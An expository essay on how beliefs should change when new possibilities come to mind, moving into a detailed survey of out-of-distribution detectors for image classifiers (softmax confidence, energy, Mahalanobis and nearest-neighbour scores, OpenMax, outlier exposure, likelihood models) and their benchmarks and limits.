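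The rule does not determine the 0.2, so she has to choose it. Karni and Vierø (2016) later extended the theory to people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine, and represented how likely those people think such a discovery is. Someone with a record of the source could use the Good-Turing estimate as a guide to that probability. The earlier calculation with e also kept the old ratio of cat to dog, since it divided 1 − e equally between them.

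Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may hold in restricted settings, but deny that rationality always requires it. In one of their counterexamples, your partner has told you that she must work late, but you see her enter your best friend's house and become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely than before, relative to their being merely warm friends, and this change in the ratio is not irrational.

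In another of their cases, you are wondering whether a cinema will show a thriller or a comedy tonight, and whether it will be in French or German. You then realise that the film's language might be easy or difficult. You expect easy language because you think the owner is simple-minded, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely relative to a comedy than before.

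A defender of the rule could reply that you should have drawn the conclusion about thrillers already. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you could not make the inference until you had thought of the language as something that might be easy or difficult. A defender could also divide the change into two steps, where you first add the new possibility without changing the old ratios and then revise those ratios. Steele and Stefánsson dismiss this as artificial because nothing would prompt the learning in the second step. That seems too hasty for the surprise party. You had already used the sight of your partner at the door as evidence, with an incomplete list of explanations, so reassessing that evidence with the party on the list is hardly spontaneous. But this reply requires the credences you had before you saw her, and in many cases nobody could say what credences a person had before she had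 any of her relevant evidence.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, shows that the rule can go wrong even when the new possibility excludes the old ones. The fox looks like a safer case than the party for this reason, since a fox is neither a cat nor a dog, whereas a party is compatible with warm friendship and makes the visit easier to explain on that hypothesis. In Mahtani's example, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give the landlord and Bob a credence of 0.5 each. As far as you are aware, Bob is the only tenant, so your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If you follow the rule and keep the ratio of "Bob" to "a tenant" at one to one, the other tenant gets nothing. The sensible response is to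 keep Bob and the landlord equal and let "a tenant" rise. If the other tenant gets 0.2, Bob and the landlord get 0.4 each, and "a tenant" gets 0.6.

Now suppose you are about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads, tails and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. This time heads and tails should stay at 0.5, and the probability of Stonehenge should come only from "lion". This case has the same structure and starting numbers as the shower case, so no rule that uses only those can be right about both. Steele and Stefánsson have suggested keeping the ratio between two hypotheses only when the new possibility has no evidential bearing on how they compare. Mahtani shows that this allows the right answer about the shower but gives the wrong one about the coin. Heads and "lion"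 would have to stay equal because both exclude Stonehenge, and tails, which now includes both lion and Stonehenge, would become more likely than heads.

The fox can resemble either case. Suppose a warden has told the woman that 60 per cent of the animals photographed belong to the dog family, and she took this to mean dogs. When she thinks of foxes and gives them a probability of 0.2, she should take all of it from "dog", which leaves cat and dog at 0.4 each. The odds of dog over cat fall from 3:2 to 1:1, whereas reverse Bayesianism would have kept them at 3:2. If the classifier then reports "dog", its confusion table still multiplies the odds by 19, giving 19:1 instead of 28.5:1.

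Mahtani's explanation is that people often have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. If the singer shouts that he is the other tenant, you will be mildly surprised in a communal house you are visiting for the first time, and astonished in a small flat where you have stayed for years. The difference suggests that you already regarded another tenant as more likely in the house than in the flat. Such attitudes, together with any new evidence, can help explain where the new credence should come from. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a different lesson from her cases. He separates revising one's awareness from extending one's beliefs to the new possibilities, and argues that we need a theory of the revision first. The woman with the photograph would presumably have to settle whether "fox" is a third category beside cat and dog or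 a division within the dog family before asking which ratio to keep.

Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the original theory so that a discovery can also rule out possibilities the person had taken seriously. All of these proposals still require background knowledge. The woman can draw on what she knows about where foxes live, because she has known about them all her life, even if she forgot them for a moment. Mahtani allows that her account may not cover radically new concepts, and Leibniz's contemporaries could hardly have had an attitude to a disease that nobody had yet described.

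## How do classifiers handle unseen categories, and how do detectors try to flag them?

How often a classifier labels an unfamiliar animal "dog" (q in the earlier calculations) depends on how the network turns a photograph into logits. Networks often give high confidence to unfamiliar things, so a user who disregards low-confidence answers can still be misled when q is large. For example, *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows a program that finds objects in pictures labeling a giraffe "horse" with a confidence of 0.96.

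### Why a network can be confident about a fox

With two labels, the softmax value for "dog" depends only on how far the dog logit, d, exceeds the cat logit, c:

softmax value for "dog" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − c)))

A logit lead of 4 gives a confidence of 0.982, whether the logits are 4 and 0 or 1 and −3. So the fox gets a high confidence if its long muzzle counts strongly for "dog" over "cat", even if it doesn't look much like any dog in the training set. At best, this confidence supports a conditional belief, as the confusion table did.

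Confidence can even increase as inputs become stranger. In 2019, Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave other numbers unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If all of a picture's pixel values are multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the picture eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two labels tie for the fastest rise, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit. With two labels, a gap of 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995.

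This theorem explains confident answers to extreme inputs better than it explains the confident answer to the fox photograph. Pixel values have a maximum, so no camera can produce the most extreme inputs the theorem covers, and a photograph of a fox has ordinary pixel values.

A different explanation, which does apply to ordinary photographs, is that training does not reward a network for keeping information that is useless for choosing between its labels. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers whose training images all belong to one domain, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. Because every training image is a tissue slide, that fact doesn't help the network tell one type of tissue from another, and the network can drop it. It may then be unable to detect that a new image is not a tissue slide. The paper's example is a model that classifies Barney,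 a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it ignores the purple.

They also offer a proof. Let z be the network's internal representation of an input x, and let y be the label. The mutual information I(a; b) measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. They assume that training minimises

I(x; z) − β × I(z; y)

The left-hand term penalises everything the representation retains about the input, the right-hand term rewards what it retains about the label, and β sets their relative weight. Yang, Kar and colleagues divide the input into class features and domain features and assume that the two are independent. Retaining domain features increases the penalty but not the reward, since the domain never varies in training. A representation that minimises the total while keeping everything relevant to the label therefore contains no information about the domain, a result they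 call domain feature collapse.

The proof describes an ideal case that real training may not reach. To cover partial collapse, the paper uses Fano's inequality, which relates the error rate of a guess to the information available for making it, and argues that detection is still unreliable when only a little domain information remains. The paper infers the mutual information in trained networks from detector performance rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that a network might keep the information while the detector fails to use it.

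Two studies provide some independent support. Lee and colleagues measured how well different layers of an object-detection network separated known objects from unknown ones. The best layer was the last one before the parts built only for the known labels, and the separation fell quickly after it. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) observed that the softmax values of networks trained on labels become sharply more concentrated near the final layers. By the same reasoning, the network may hardly represent the fox's bushy red tail if tails don't help to separate cats from dogs, even though the tail may be the clearest sign that the animal is neither.

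### The simplest detector, and how to set its threshold

An OOD detector gives each input a score and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a very simple one in 2017, which *SABRE* (2026) describes as the earliest of its kind and still the most cited. Its score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), in other words the classifier's own confidence:

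MSP(x) = max over k of [exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)]

Here z_k is the logit for label k. The detector flags inputs with a low MSP, so it effectively tests whether two or more known labels are nearly tied for the highest logit. It can catch a fox that looks about as much like a cat as a dog, but it will miss a fox that the classifier labels "dog" with a confidence of 0.97.

The makers of the cat-dog classifier have no foxes, so they have to set the threshold with familiar photographs. They could score 1,000 held-out photographs of cats and dogs and choose the threshold that lets 950 of them pass. Lee and colleagues give an exact version. If n held-out inputs have familiarity scores, the rank of a new input is

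u = (1 + number of held-out scores at or below the new score) / (n + 1)

and the detector flags the input if u is at most α. With 999 held-out photographs and α at 0.05, it flags a new photograph if no more than 49 of them score as low or lower. By the same argument as in conformal prediction, a familiar photograph that is exchangeable with the held-out ones has at most a 5 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm.

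This guarantee holds for any score, including one drawn at random. It limits false alarms about cats and dogs but not how many foxes the detector misses.

### FPR@95 and AUROC

Researchers have to collect unfamiliar inputs to find out how many go unflagged. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls AUROC and FPR@95 the two most common measures of the results.

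FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar inputs. FPR stands for "false positive rate", and a "positive" in this literature is usually an input accepted as familiar. *Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a different measure. It sets the threshold to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs and reports the share of familiar inputs wrongly rejected, so its figures are not comparable with the usual ones.

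AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher strangeness score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. It does not depend on a threshold. Suppose four familiar dogs have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 7, and three unfamiliar foxes have scores of 4, 6 and 8. The fox has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible fox-dog pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The full name, "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", comes from another way to calculate the same number, which is to plot the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve.

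AUROC and FPR@95 can disagree. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) assembled 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that show something outside its 1,000 categories, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". They tested 21 detectors on a strong recent network. The best AUROC was almost the same on these pictures (0.84) as on an older collection called IN1k-OOD (0.83), but the best FPR@95 was worse (65 per cent, compared with 48 per cent). AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use because they would reject most familiar inputs.

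A detector's flag is evidence, so Bayes' rule applies to it. A detector with an FPR@95 of 65 per cent flags 35 per cent of unfamiliar inputs and 5 per cent of familiar ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that an input is unfamiliar by 7. If the user's prior probability that an input belonged to an unseen category was 0.1, a flag raises it to 0.44, while a pass lowers it only to 0.07. But the 35 per cent describes one collection of unfamiliar pictures, and another collection would give a different figure.

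An average false-alarm rate can also hide large differences between kinds of object. In an artificial example from Lee and colleagues, the detector's score is a distance that averages 0 for large familiar objects and 10 for small familiar ones, and is 2 higher for unfamiliar objects of either size. A single threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar objects catches none of the large unfamiliar ones, because their scores are well below those of small familiar objects. Comparing each object only with others of its own size raises the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.92.

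MSP does poorly by these measures in some settings where the task looks trivial. Yang, Kar and colleagues took a network that had already learned from ImageNet and trained it further to classify colon tissue. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar slides, MSP accepted 3 per cent of chest X-rays, 38 per cent of handwritten digits and 96 per cent of photographs of textures. The average over eight such collections was 53 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives that figure for the digits alone, but its detailed results do not support this.)

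MSP also has trouble telling a fox from a dog that looks rather like a cat. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared detectors across 56 versions of the same network. MSP's average AUROC was 0.91 for separating unfamiliar images from correctly labelled familiar ones, but only 0.68 for separating them from mislabelled familiar ones. This gap is expected because MSP measures competition between known labels, and the catlike dog produces that competition too.

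### Energy and other scores from the logits

Softmax throws away the overall height of the logits. In 2020, Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed a score that keeps it, the energy:

E(x) = −T × log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

T is a constant, usually 1, and the logarithm is natural. Low energy is supposed to indicate a familiar input. Detectors often reverse the sign so that a high score means familiar. When T is 1, the reversed score is the "log-sum-exp" of the logits. The table compares this score with MSP for three photographs.

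| Logits for "dog" and "cat" | MSP | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0.982 | 4.02 |
| 8 and 4 | 0.982 | 8.02 |
| 8 and 8 | 0.500 | 8.69 |

An energy detector with a threshold at 6 would flag the top photograph and accept the other two, while an MSP detector with a threshold at 0.9 would flag only the bottom one. MSP depends on whether one label scores well above the rest, and energy depends on whether any label scores high. An MSP detector would therefore flag a photograph with equally strong signs of cat and dog, but an energy detector would accept it.

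It is less clear why a low log-sum-exp should indicate an unseen category. The usual training procedure scores a network only on its softmax values, which stay the same if both logits rise by 4, so it doesn't tie the overall height of the logits to familiarity. Unfamiliar inputs often do produce lower logits, probably because they contain fewer of the features the network learned to respond to, but this needs to be checked for each network.

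The maximum logit score, a simpler relative of energy, uses only the highest logit. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) note in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that it often performs much like MSP on small collections such as CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, but can do substantially better on ImageNet, which has a thousand. With more labels, a familiar picture can more easily fit several of them almost equally well.

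Several newer methods adjust the network's activations before calculating an energy score. ReAct caps unusually large activations, since unfamiliar inputs sometimes produce a few extreme values that raise the logits. ASH removes some activations and rescales the rest, while SCALE rescales them all without removing any.

### Distances from the training examples

Just before it calculates logits, a network has reduced the photograph to a list of perhaps several hundred or a few thousand numbers, its features. A detector can compare these with the features of the training photographs and ignore the logits. Kimin Lee and colleagues did this in 2018 with the Mahalanobis distance. For each category c, the detector finds the average feature list μ_c. It also estimates a matrix Σ, shared by all the categories, that describes how widely features vary around these averages and which of them vary together.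 The distance of a new input with features φ(x) is

d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

and the score is the smallest such distance over all the categories. With a single feature, this is just the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the average. Suppose there are two unrelated features, and dogs vary with a standard deviation of 10 on one and 1 on the other. A photograph 6 units from the average dog scores 0.36 if the difference is entirely in the widely varying feature, and 36 if it is entirely in the other.

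The Mahalanobis score measures how close an input is to the centre of a known category, on the assumption that the categories form clouds of the same elliptical shape. Two variants are now common. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance from the centre of all the training data, so features that are odd for every category count for less. Mahalanobis++, which Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein introduced in 2025, first rescales every feature vector to length one.

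The nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume any shape. Bhatti and colleagues define it as the average distance from the new input to its k nearest training examples x_1, …, x_k:

s(x) = (1/k) × Σ_i ‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖

One nearest-neighbour detector uses k = 5, and others use larger values or only the distance to the k-th neighbour. Suppose the training dogs are all chihuahuas or wolfhounds and form two separate clusters, with the average dog in the empty space between them. A fox that lands in that space has a small Mahalanobis distance but is far from every training photograph, so the nearest-neighbour score can flag it.

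Both scores depend heavily on which features the network computes. Bhatti and colleagues trained classifiers on six of CIFAR-10's categories and tested detectors on the other four. With features from one older network, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. With features from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, the same formula reached 0.88.

For the colon-tissue classifier, the two distance scores accepted only about 13 per cent of the inputs from other domains on average, compared with 53 per cent for MSP. Yang, Kar and colleagues' reasoning about such results implies that the trained features still held a fair amount of domain information. The collapse was therefore far from complete, and MSP failed partly because it uses so little of the information in the features.

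They then calculated nearest-neighbour distances from the features of DINOv2, a network that others had trained on a vast, varied collection of unlabelled images. This detector accepted almost none of the digits, X-rays or textures. But it accepted 67 per cent of slides of colon tissue types that the researchers had held out of training, compared with 40 per cent when they used the classifier's own features. DINOv2 easily separates tissue from textures but is poor at telling one type of tissue from another.

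Their remedy uses both sets of features. The first detector uses DINOv2's features to measure how far an input is from its nearest training images, and rejects it if that distance is greater than it is for 99 per cent of the training images themselves. A second detector then checks the remaining inputs using the classifier's features. Together they accepted 0.2 per cent of inputs from other domains and about 42 per cent of inputs from the held-out tissue types. The first detector failed on a collection of rock photographs, where unusual training images, including one of a marble countertop, had pushed its threshold too high. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) instead tries to fix the problem during training, using a teacher network as a guide.

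A fox is more like the held-out tissue than like the digits because it belongs to the same broad domain as the cats and dogs, so filtering by domain would not exclude it.

### Open-space risk and OpenMax

Another line of work tries to limit the region of inputs to which a label can apply at all. A rule that separates cats from dogs with a straight line assigns "dog" to everything on one side, however far away. In 2013, Walter Scheirer and colleagues defined open-space risk to describe what is wrong with this. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier assigns the label and 0 elsewhere, let O be the open space far from all the training examples, and let S be a large region that contains both O and the training examples. Then

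open-space risk = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Open space risk is the share of the region labeled "dog" that lies far from any training example. The 1-vs-set machine keeps both this risk and the number of training errors low. It adds a second boundary parallel to the classifier's first, and labels an input "dog" only if it falls between the two.

The idea is sensible, but the formula measures the volume of a region, not how often inputs fall in it. A vast region could be harmless because no photographs fall there, while all the fox photographs could fall in a small gap among the dogs. Someone also has to choose the distance that counts as "far".

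OpenMax, which Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult introduced in 2016, applies a similar idea to neural networks. For each category, it averages the logits of the training examples that the network labelled correctly. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances between those examples' logits and the average. For a new input, this distribution gives a probability that the input is too far from the average to belong to the category. OpenMax reduces the category's logit accordingly, adds the amount removed to the logit for a new "unknown" label, and applies softmax to all the logits, including the new one.

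Suppose a fox has logits of 8 for "dog" and 4 for "cat", and its distance from the average dog gives a probability of 0.75 that it is too far out. OpenMax moves three quarters of the 8 to "unknown". If we leave the cat logit unchanged for simplicity, the new logits are 2 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and 6 for "unknown", and softmax gives "unknown" about 0.87. The score measures whether the logits are extreme for the category they favour, so if a fox produces the same logits as a typical dog, its distance is small and OpenMax moves nothing to "unknown".

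### Training on examples of something else

The makers could also show the network some strangers. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich proposed in 2019, they add a large collection of miscellaneous images and train the network to spread its confidence evenly over the known labels whenever it receives one. With K labels, training minimises

average over familiar images of [−log p_y(x)] + λ × average over outliers of [−(1/K) × Σ_k log p_k(x)]

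where p_k is the softmax value for label k, y is the correct label and λ sets the weight of the outliers. For an outlier with softmax values of 0.5 and 0.5, the penalty in the right-hand brackets is 0.69, the lowest possible with two labels. For values of 0.98 and 0.02, it is 1.97. After training, the makers can use MSP as before.

A low MSP can now mean that the input resembles the outliers, or that cat and dog received similar probabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the benefit extended to kinds of image that were not in the outlier collection, but this is not guaranteed. If the outliers were all landscapes and furniture, the network might learn to separate animals from everything else and remain just as confident when shown a fox.

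The makers could instead give the outliers a label of their own, "other". The network then has K + 1 labels, and the score is the softmax value

p_other(x) = exp(z_other) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

with "other" included in the sum. The classifier now has a correct answer for a fox, but "other" has the same weakness as the "not dog" label tested only on cats. If the images behind it were all landscapes, a fox still looks much more like a dog. Detectors based on models that learned from captions can list the names of extra categories instead of collecting pictures of them, but they too depend on what someone thought to list.

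### Likelihood under a generative model

The detectors so far all start from a classifier. Others start from a generative model, which learns which images are probable, regardless of their labels. Some generative models can calculate a probability density p(x) for any image, and the detector uses log p(x) as its score, flagging images that score low. This seems to address the problem directly, because a photograph from a new source should be improbable under a good model of the old source.

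Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that detectors can fail badly when they flag inputs to which a generative model assigns low density. They trained generative models on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher densities to the house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own pictures, so such a detector would have classed the house numbers as familiar.

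When an input has many dimensions, the inputs with the highest density can look very different from typical samples. Suppose an "image" consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The image with the highest density is flat grey, with every number equal to 0. Its density is about e to the power of 500 times that of an ordinary sample. Yet practically no sample will ever look like it, because the squares of the 1,000 numbers nearly always add up to between 850 and 1,150. Nalisnick and colleagues gave a related explanation for their result, which was that the house numbers had similar average pixel values to the CIFAR-10 pictures but varied less, so they sat near the middle of the distribution.

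Detectors use competition between labels, logit strength, distance and density as indirect measures of whether the correct label is on the classifier's list. Some researchers conclude that these methods measure the wrong thing, and there are proofs that under some conditions no detector can be learned.

### Which detectors are in use, and why their ranking changes

Recent papers concentrate on detectors that can be attached to an already trained classifier. *TriScore* (2026) compares its own method with 15 of these, including MSP, maximum logit, energy, ReAct, ASH, SCALE and nearest neighbours. It deliberately excludes methods that need retraining or a collection of outliers, such as outlier exposure and an added "other" label. OpenMax is not among the 15 either. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors of the same general type on eight classifiers. Variants of the Mahalanobis distance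 did best for six of the classifiers, but only by a small margin, and even the best combination of classifier and detector accepted 64 per cent of the unfamiliar pictures.

*SABRE* criticises the assumption that a detector which does well on a standard test will do equally well in use. Krumpl and colleagues provide good evidence for this criticism. They tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, using eight collections of unfamiliar images. The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of detector and training recipe accounted for another 21 per cent, far more than either the detector or the recipe did alone.

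SCALE had the best average rank, but SCALE, ASH and ReAct all performed at or near their best on the network trained with the original recipe. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that the detectors' inventors developed them on networks of that kind. Some modern recipes blend pairs of training images, which raises accuracy but also compresses the features and narrows the range of the highest logits. This leaves less signal for detectors that rely on unusually large internal values. GRAM, an older detector that checks correlations between features in many layers, was more consistent and lost less than two percentage points on average when the recipe changed.

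The classifier's accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to how well unseen categories were detected. Among networks less accurate than the original, which labelled 76 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, greater accuracy went with better detection. Above that level the relation was slightly negative, with a rank correlation of −0.08. That is too weak to show that accuracy generally harms detection, but it gives no reason to expect that raising accuracy further will improve it. The cat-dog program could go from 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and flag no more foxes than before.

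Which detection score works best also depends on the network's design and how unfamiliar the inputs are. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on two main designs. On VGG-13, an older type of image network, energy and maximum logit did best with unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, while scores based on the geometry of the features did best with more remote images. On a vision transformer, a newer design, the leading scores mostly measured how badly a few main directions of variation in the training features could reproduce the new input. A ranking that changes with unfamiliarity is hard to use, because users would need to know how unfamiliar the inputs will be before choosing a detector.

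Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to choose detectors using only the classifier. They measured neural collapse, the tendency of a trained network to pack each category's features tightly around their average and spread these averages evenly apart. They used eight such measurements on VGG-13 networks to build a rule that shortlists detectors without any unfamiliar data. On ResNet-18, a related design, the performance gap between the best shortlisted detector and the best available one was 55 to 80 per cent smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector. On 47 ImageNet classifiers and on vision transformers, however, the rule did about as well as a random shortlist of the same length.

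Many comparisons also use unfamiliar data before the final test. Krumpl and colleagues tuned detectors that had adjustable settings on a validation set of both familiar and unfamiliar images. This is fair for comparing methods, but the owner of the cat-dog classifier may have no such set.

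## How well do the detectors work, and what can no detector learn?

Someone who asks whether a photograph shows something other than a cat or a dog wants to know whether it came from a different source than the training photographs. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that the usual detectors measure something else. Distance scores measure how unusual an input's features are, and logit scores mostly measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to give. Either score can rate an odd-looking dog as strange and a fox as familiar. The paper calls building detectors from classifiers trained only on familiar data "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix".

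They think the task itself isn't hard, since anyone can tell a dog from a truck, but training doesn't require a classifier to learn features that its labels don't depend on. This extends the argument about domain feature collapse to untrained categories from the same domain, such as foxes shown to a classifier trained on dogs.

### What the features leave out

Li and colleagues trained a network on three of CIFAR-10's categories: airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95 per cent of test pictures correctly. They then tried to detect pictures of dogs with the Mahalanobis score, which had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because nothing in training had required it to distinguish the two.

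Li and colleagues also studied four networks trained on ImageNet's thousand categories, because three labels are very few. For each network, they built an "oracle", a second classifier trained to use the network's features to distinguish ImageNet pictures from those in one unfamiliar collection, and tested it on further pictures from both. Ordinary detectors lack this advantage because their makers have no unfamiliar examples to train them on. Even the oracle could not clearly separate ImageNet pictures from those in ImageNet-OOD, a collection from categories outside the thousand. Li and colleagues call the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC an irreducible error for every detector that uses those features. The same limit applies to logit scores because a network calculates its logits from the features.

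"Irreducible" seems too strong. The oracle is meant as a proxy for the best possible detector, but it is a linear classifier, which can only draw a flat boundary. A detector that can draw curved boundaries, such as nearest neighbours, might do better. The experiment is good evidence that the information is hard to extract, but it can't show that the information is gone.

Li and colleagues found a second source of error in the choice of features. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of feature lists varies most. They applied it to familiar and unfamiliar pictures together and kept between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing the directions required the unfamiliar pictures, and directions that worked well for one collection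 worked badly for another. On a small vision transformer, for example, the 32 directions found with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that collection but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist (photographs of living species). So even if the cat-dog classifier's features distinguish foxes, its owner might have no way to find out which features to use.

### Unsure about the label, or unsure about the source

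Logit scores are also unreliable when a familiar picture fits several labels. A photograph of a desk might show both a keyboard and a mouse, so a network should not strongly favor either label, even though the photograph is typical of its training data. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such pictures in ImageNet. Logit scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

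The opposite failure, high confidence on an unfamiliar input, is just as common. On the "striped" category in Textures, several ImageNet networks were about as confident as on ImageNet itself, and the logit scores did no better than chance. Across 14 networks and three collections of unfamiliar pictures, an average of 66.5 per cent of the pictures passed as familiar under MSP at the usual threshold (FPR@95). The averages for maximum logit, energy and entropy (which measures how evenly the confidence is spread) were all above 60 per cent.

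They report similar numbers for BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Detectors using logit scores accepted at least 95 per cent of sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, and between 83 and 88 per cent from QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia. (The paper's text gives a higher figure for QNLI than its detailed results.) The SNLI figure is less damaging because SNLI's pairs carry the same three labels as BART's training data. They are therefore a covariate shift, and a user who only wants correct labels may be glad that the detector accepted them.

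A score can be useful evidence even if it measures the wrong thing. With an FPR@95 of 60 per cent, a flag multiplies the odds that an input is unfamiliar by 8. A pass lowers those odds only slightly, as in the earlier example, so the results are mainly a reason not to trust a label just because the input passed.

### Attempts to repair the detectors

Combining distances and logits might help if they fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues added a rescaled Mahalanobis score to a rescaled MSP. The sum did better than either score alone for some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

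Outlier exposure, which trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of miscellaneous images, improved detection on most of the unfamiliar collections tested. It did not help with handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also made the network less accurate on CIFAR-10, its training dataset, and reduced its accuracy on altered or differently sourced pictures of the same ten categories by more than ten per cent. Using outlier exposure to detect foxes may therefore lead to more mistakes about dogs photographed at night.

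Another approach is to train several networks and look for disagreement. The uncertainty of their averaged prediction divides into two parts:

uncertainty of the average = average uncertainty of each network + disagreement between networks

If one network gives the fox a confidence of 0.99 for "dog" and another gives it 0.99 for "cat", their average is 0.5 for each label. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from their disagreement, since each network is nearly certain. Researchers call this disagreement epistemic uncertainty, and many have hoped it would reveal unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues object that it shrinks as the amount of familiar data grows, because fewer models fit the data. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs it would vanish, even though the classifier could still be shown a fox. Their experiment varied the amount of training data for a simple final layer on top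 of a fixed network, and detection got worse as the data increased.

I̶t is less clear that this applies to whole networks.

Enough data will determine the few adjustable numbers in a final layer, but two large networks can agree about every cat and dog and still disagree about foxes. The experiment did not include ensembles of separately trained networks, so for those the objection is supported only by argument.

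How well an "other" label works depends on the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", and then tested it on the remaining categories of CIFAR-100. It was good at labelling bottles and cans as "other", since these resemble cups, but bad at doing so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

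Generative models have a different problem. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input x is unfamiliar as

[e / (1 − e)] × [p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)]

A model of the familiar data supplies only the bottom right-hand term. Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. The familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and the unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. In a perfect model of the familiar numbers, −2 and 2 are equally unlikely, and using that model as a detector gives an AUROC of 0.86. In a model wrongly centred far below zero, higher numbers are less likely, and its AUROC is 0.92, the best possible. The worse model is the better detector only because the unfamiliar numbers happen to be high. If they had been centred on −2, its AUROC would have been 0.08, and nobody could know which way to shift the model without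 knowing something about the unfamiliar numbers.

Checking whether an input is typical, instead of whether its density is high, also requires choosing which statistic to check. The flat grey "image" of 1,000 zeros has a sum of squares far too low for numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, but its average is exactly what one would expect. Li and colleagues conclude that what counts as out-of-distribution is ultimately up to the user. For example, if a collection has 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, and cats and dogs are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, but a user looking for foxes doesn't want the detector to flag every dog.

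They concede that broad pretraining generally improves detection, because a network trained on more varied data learns more features, but the gains on ImageNet-OOD came slowly. With the largest of twelve networks, the oracle's AUROC was still more than five percentage points below perfect, and the best ordinary detector did worse. In a wider comparison of 54 networks, some of the highest scores came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures, so those networks had already trained on the supposedly unseen categories.

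Li and colleagues end by calling for methods to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. That is the right quantity, but estimating it requires e and some idea of what unfamiliar inputs look like. Neither familiar data nor the confusion table can supply these.

### A test on epileptic seizures

Epilepsy treatment depends partly on seizure type, and some types are so rare that a classifier may have no examples of them. Bakhtiarvand, Boult (a co-inventor of OpenMax) and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors on this problem in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*. They used 11,296 fifteen-second recordings of electrical brain activity during seizures in 206 patients. The known categories were four seizure types with at least 12 patients each. Four rarer types, including absence seizures, never appeared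 in the classifier's labelled training data.

In each of four rounds, they also trained the classifier on three of the four known types and tested the detectors on both the omitted type and the four rare ones. They repeated everything with three random divisions of the patients. The familiar test recordings always came from patients who were not in that run's training data.

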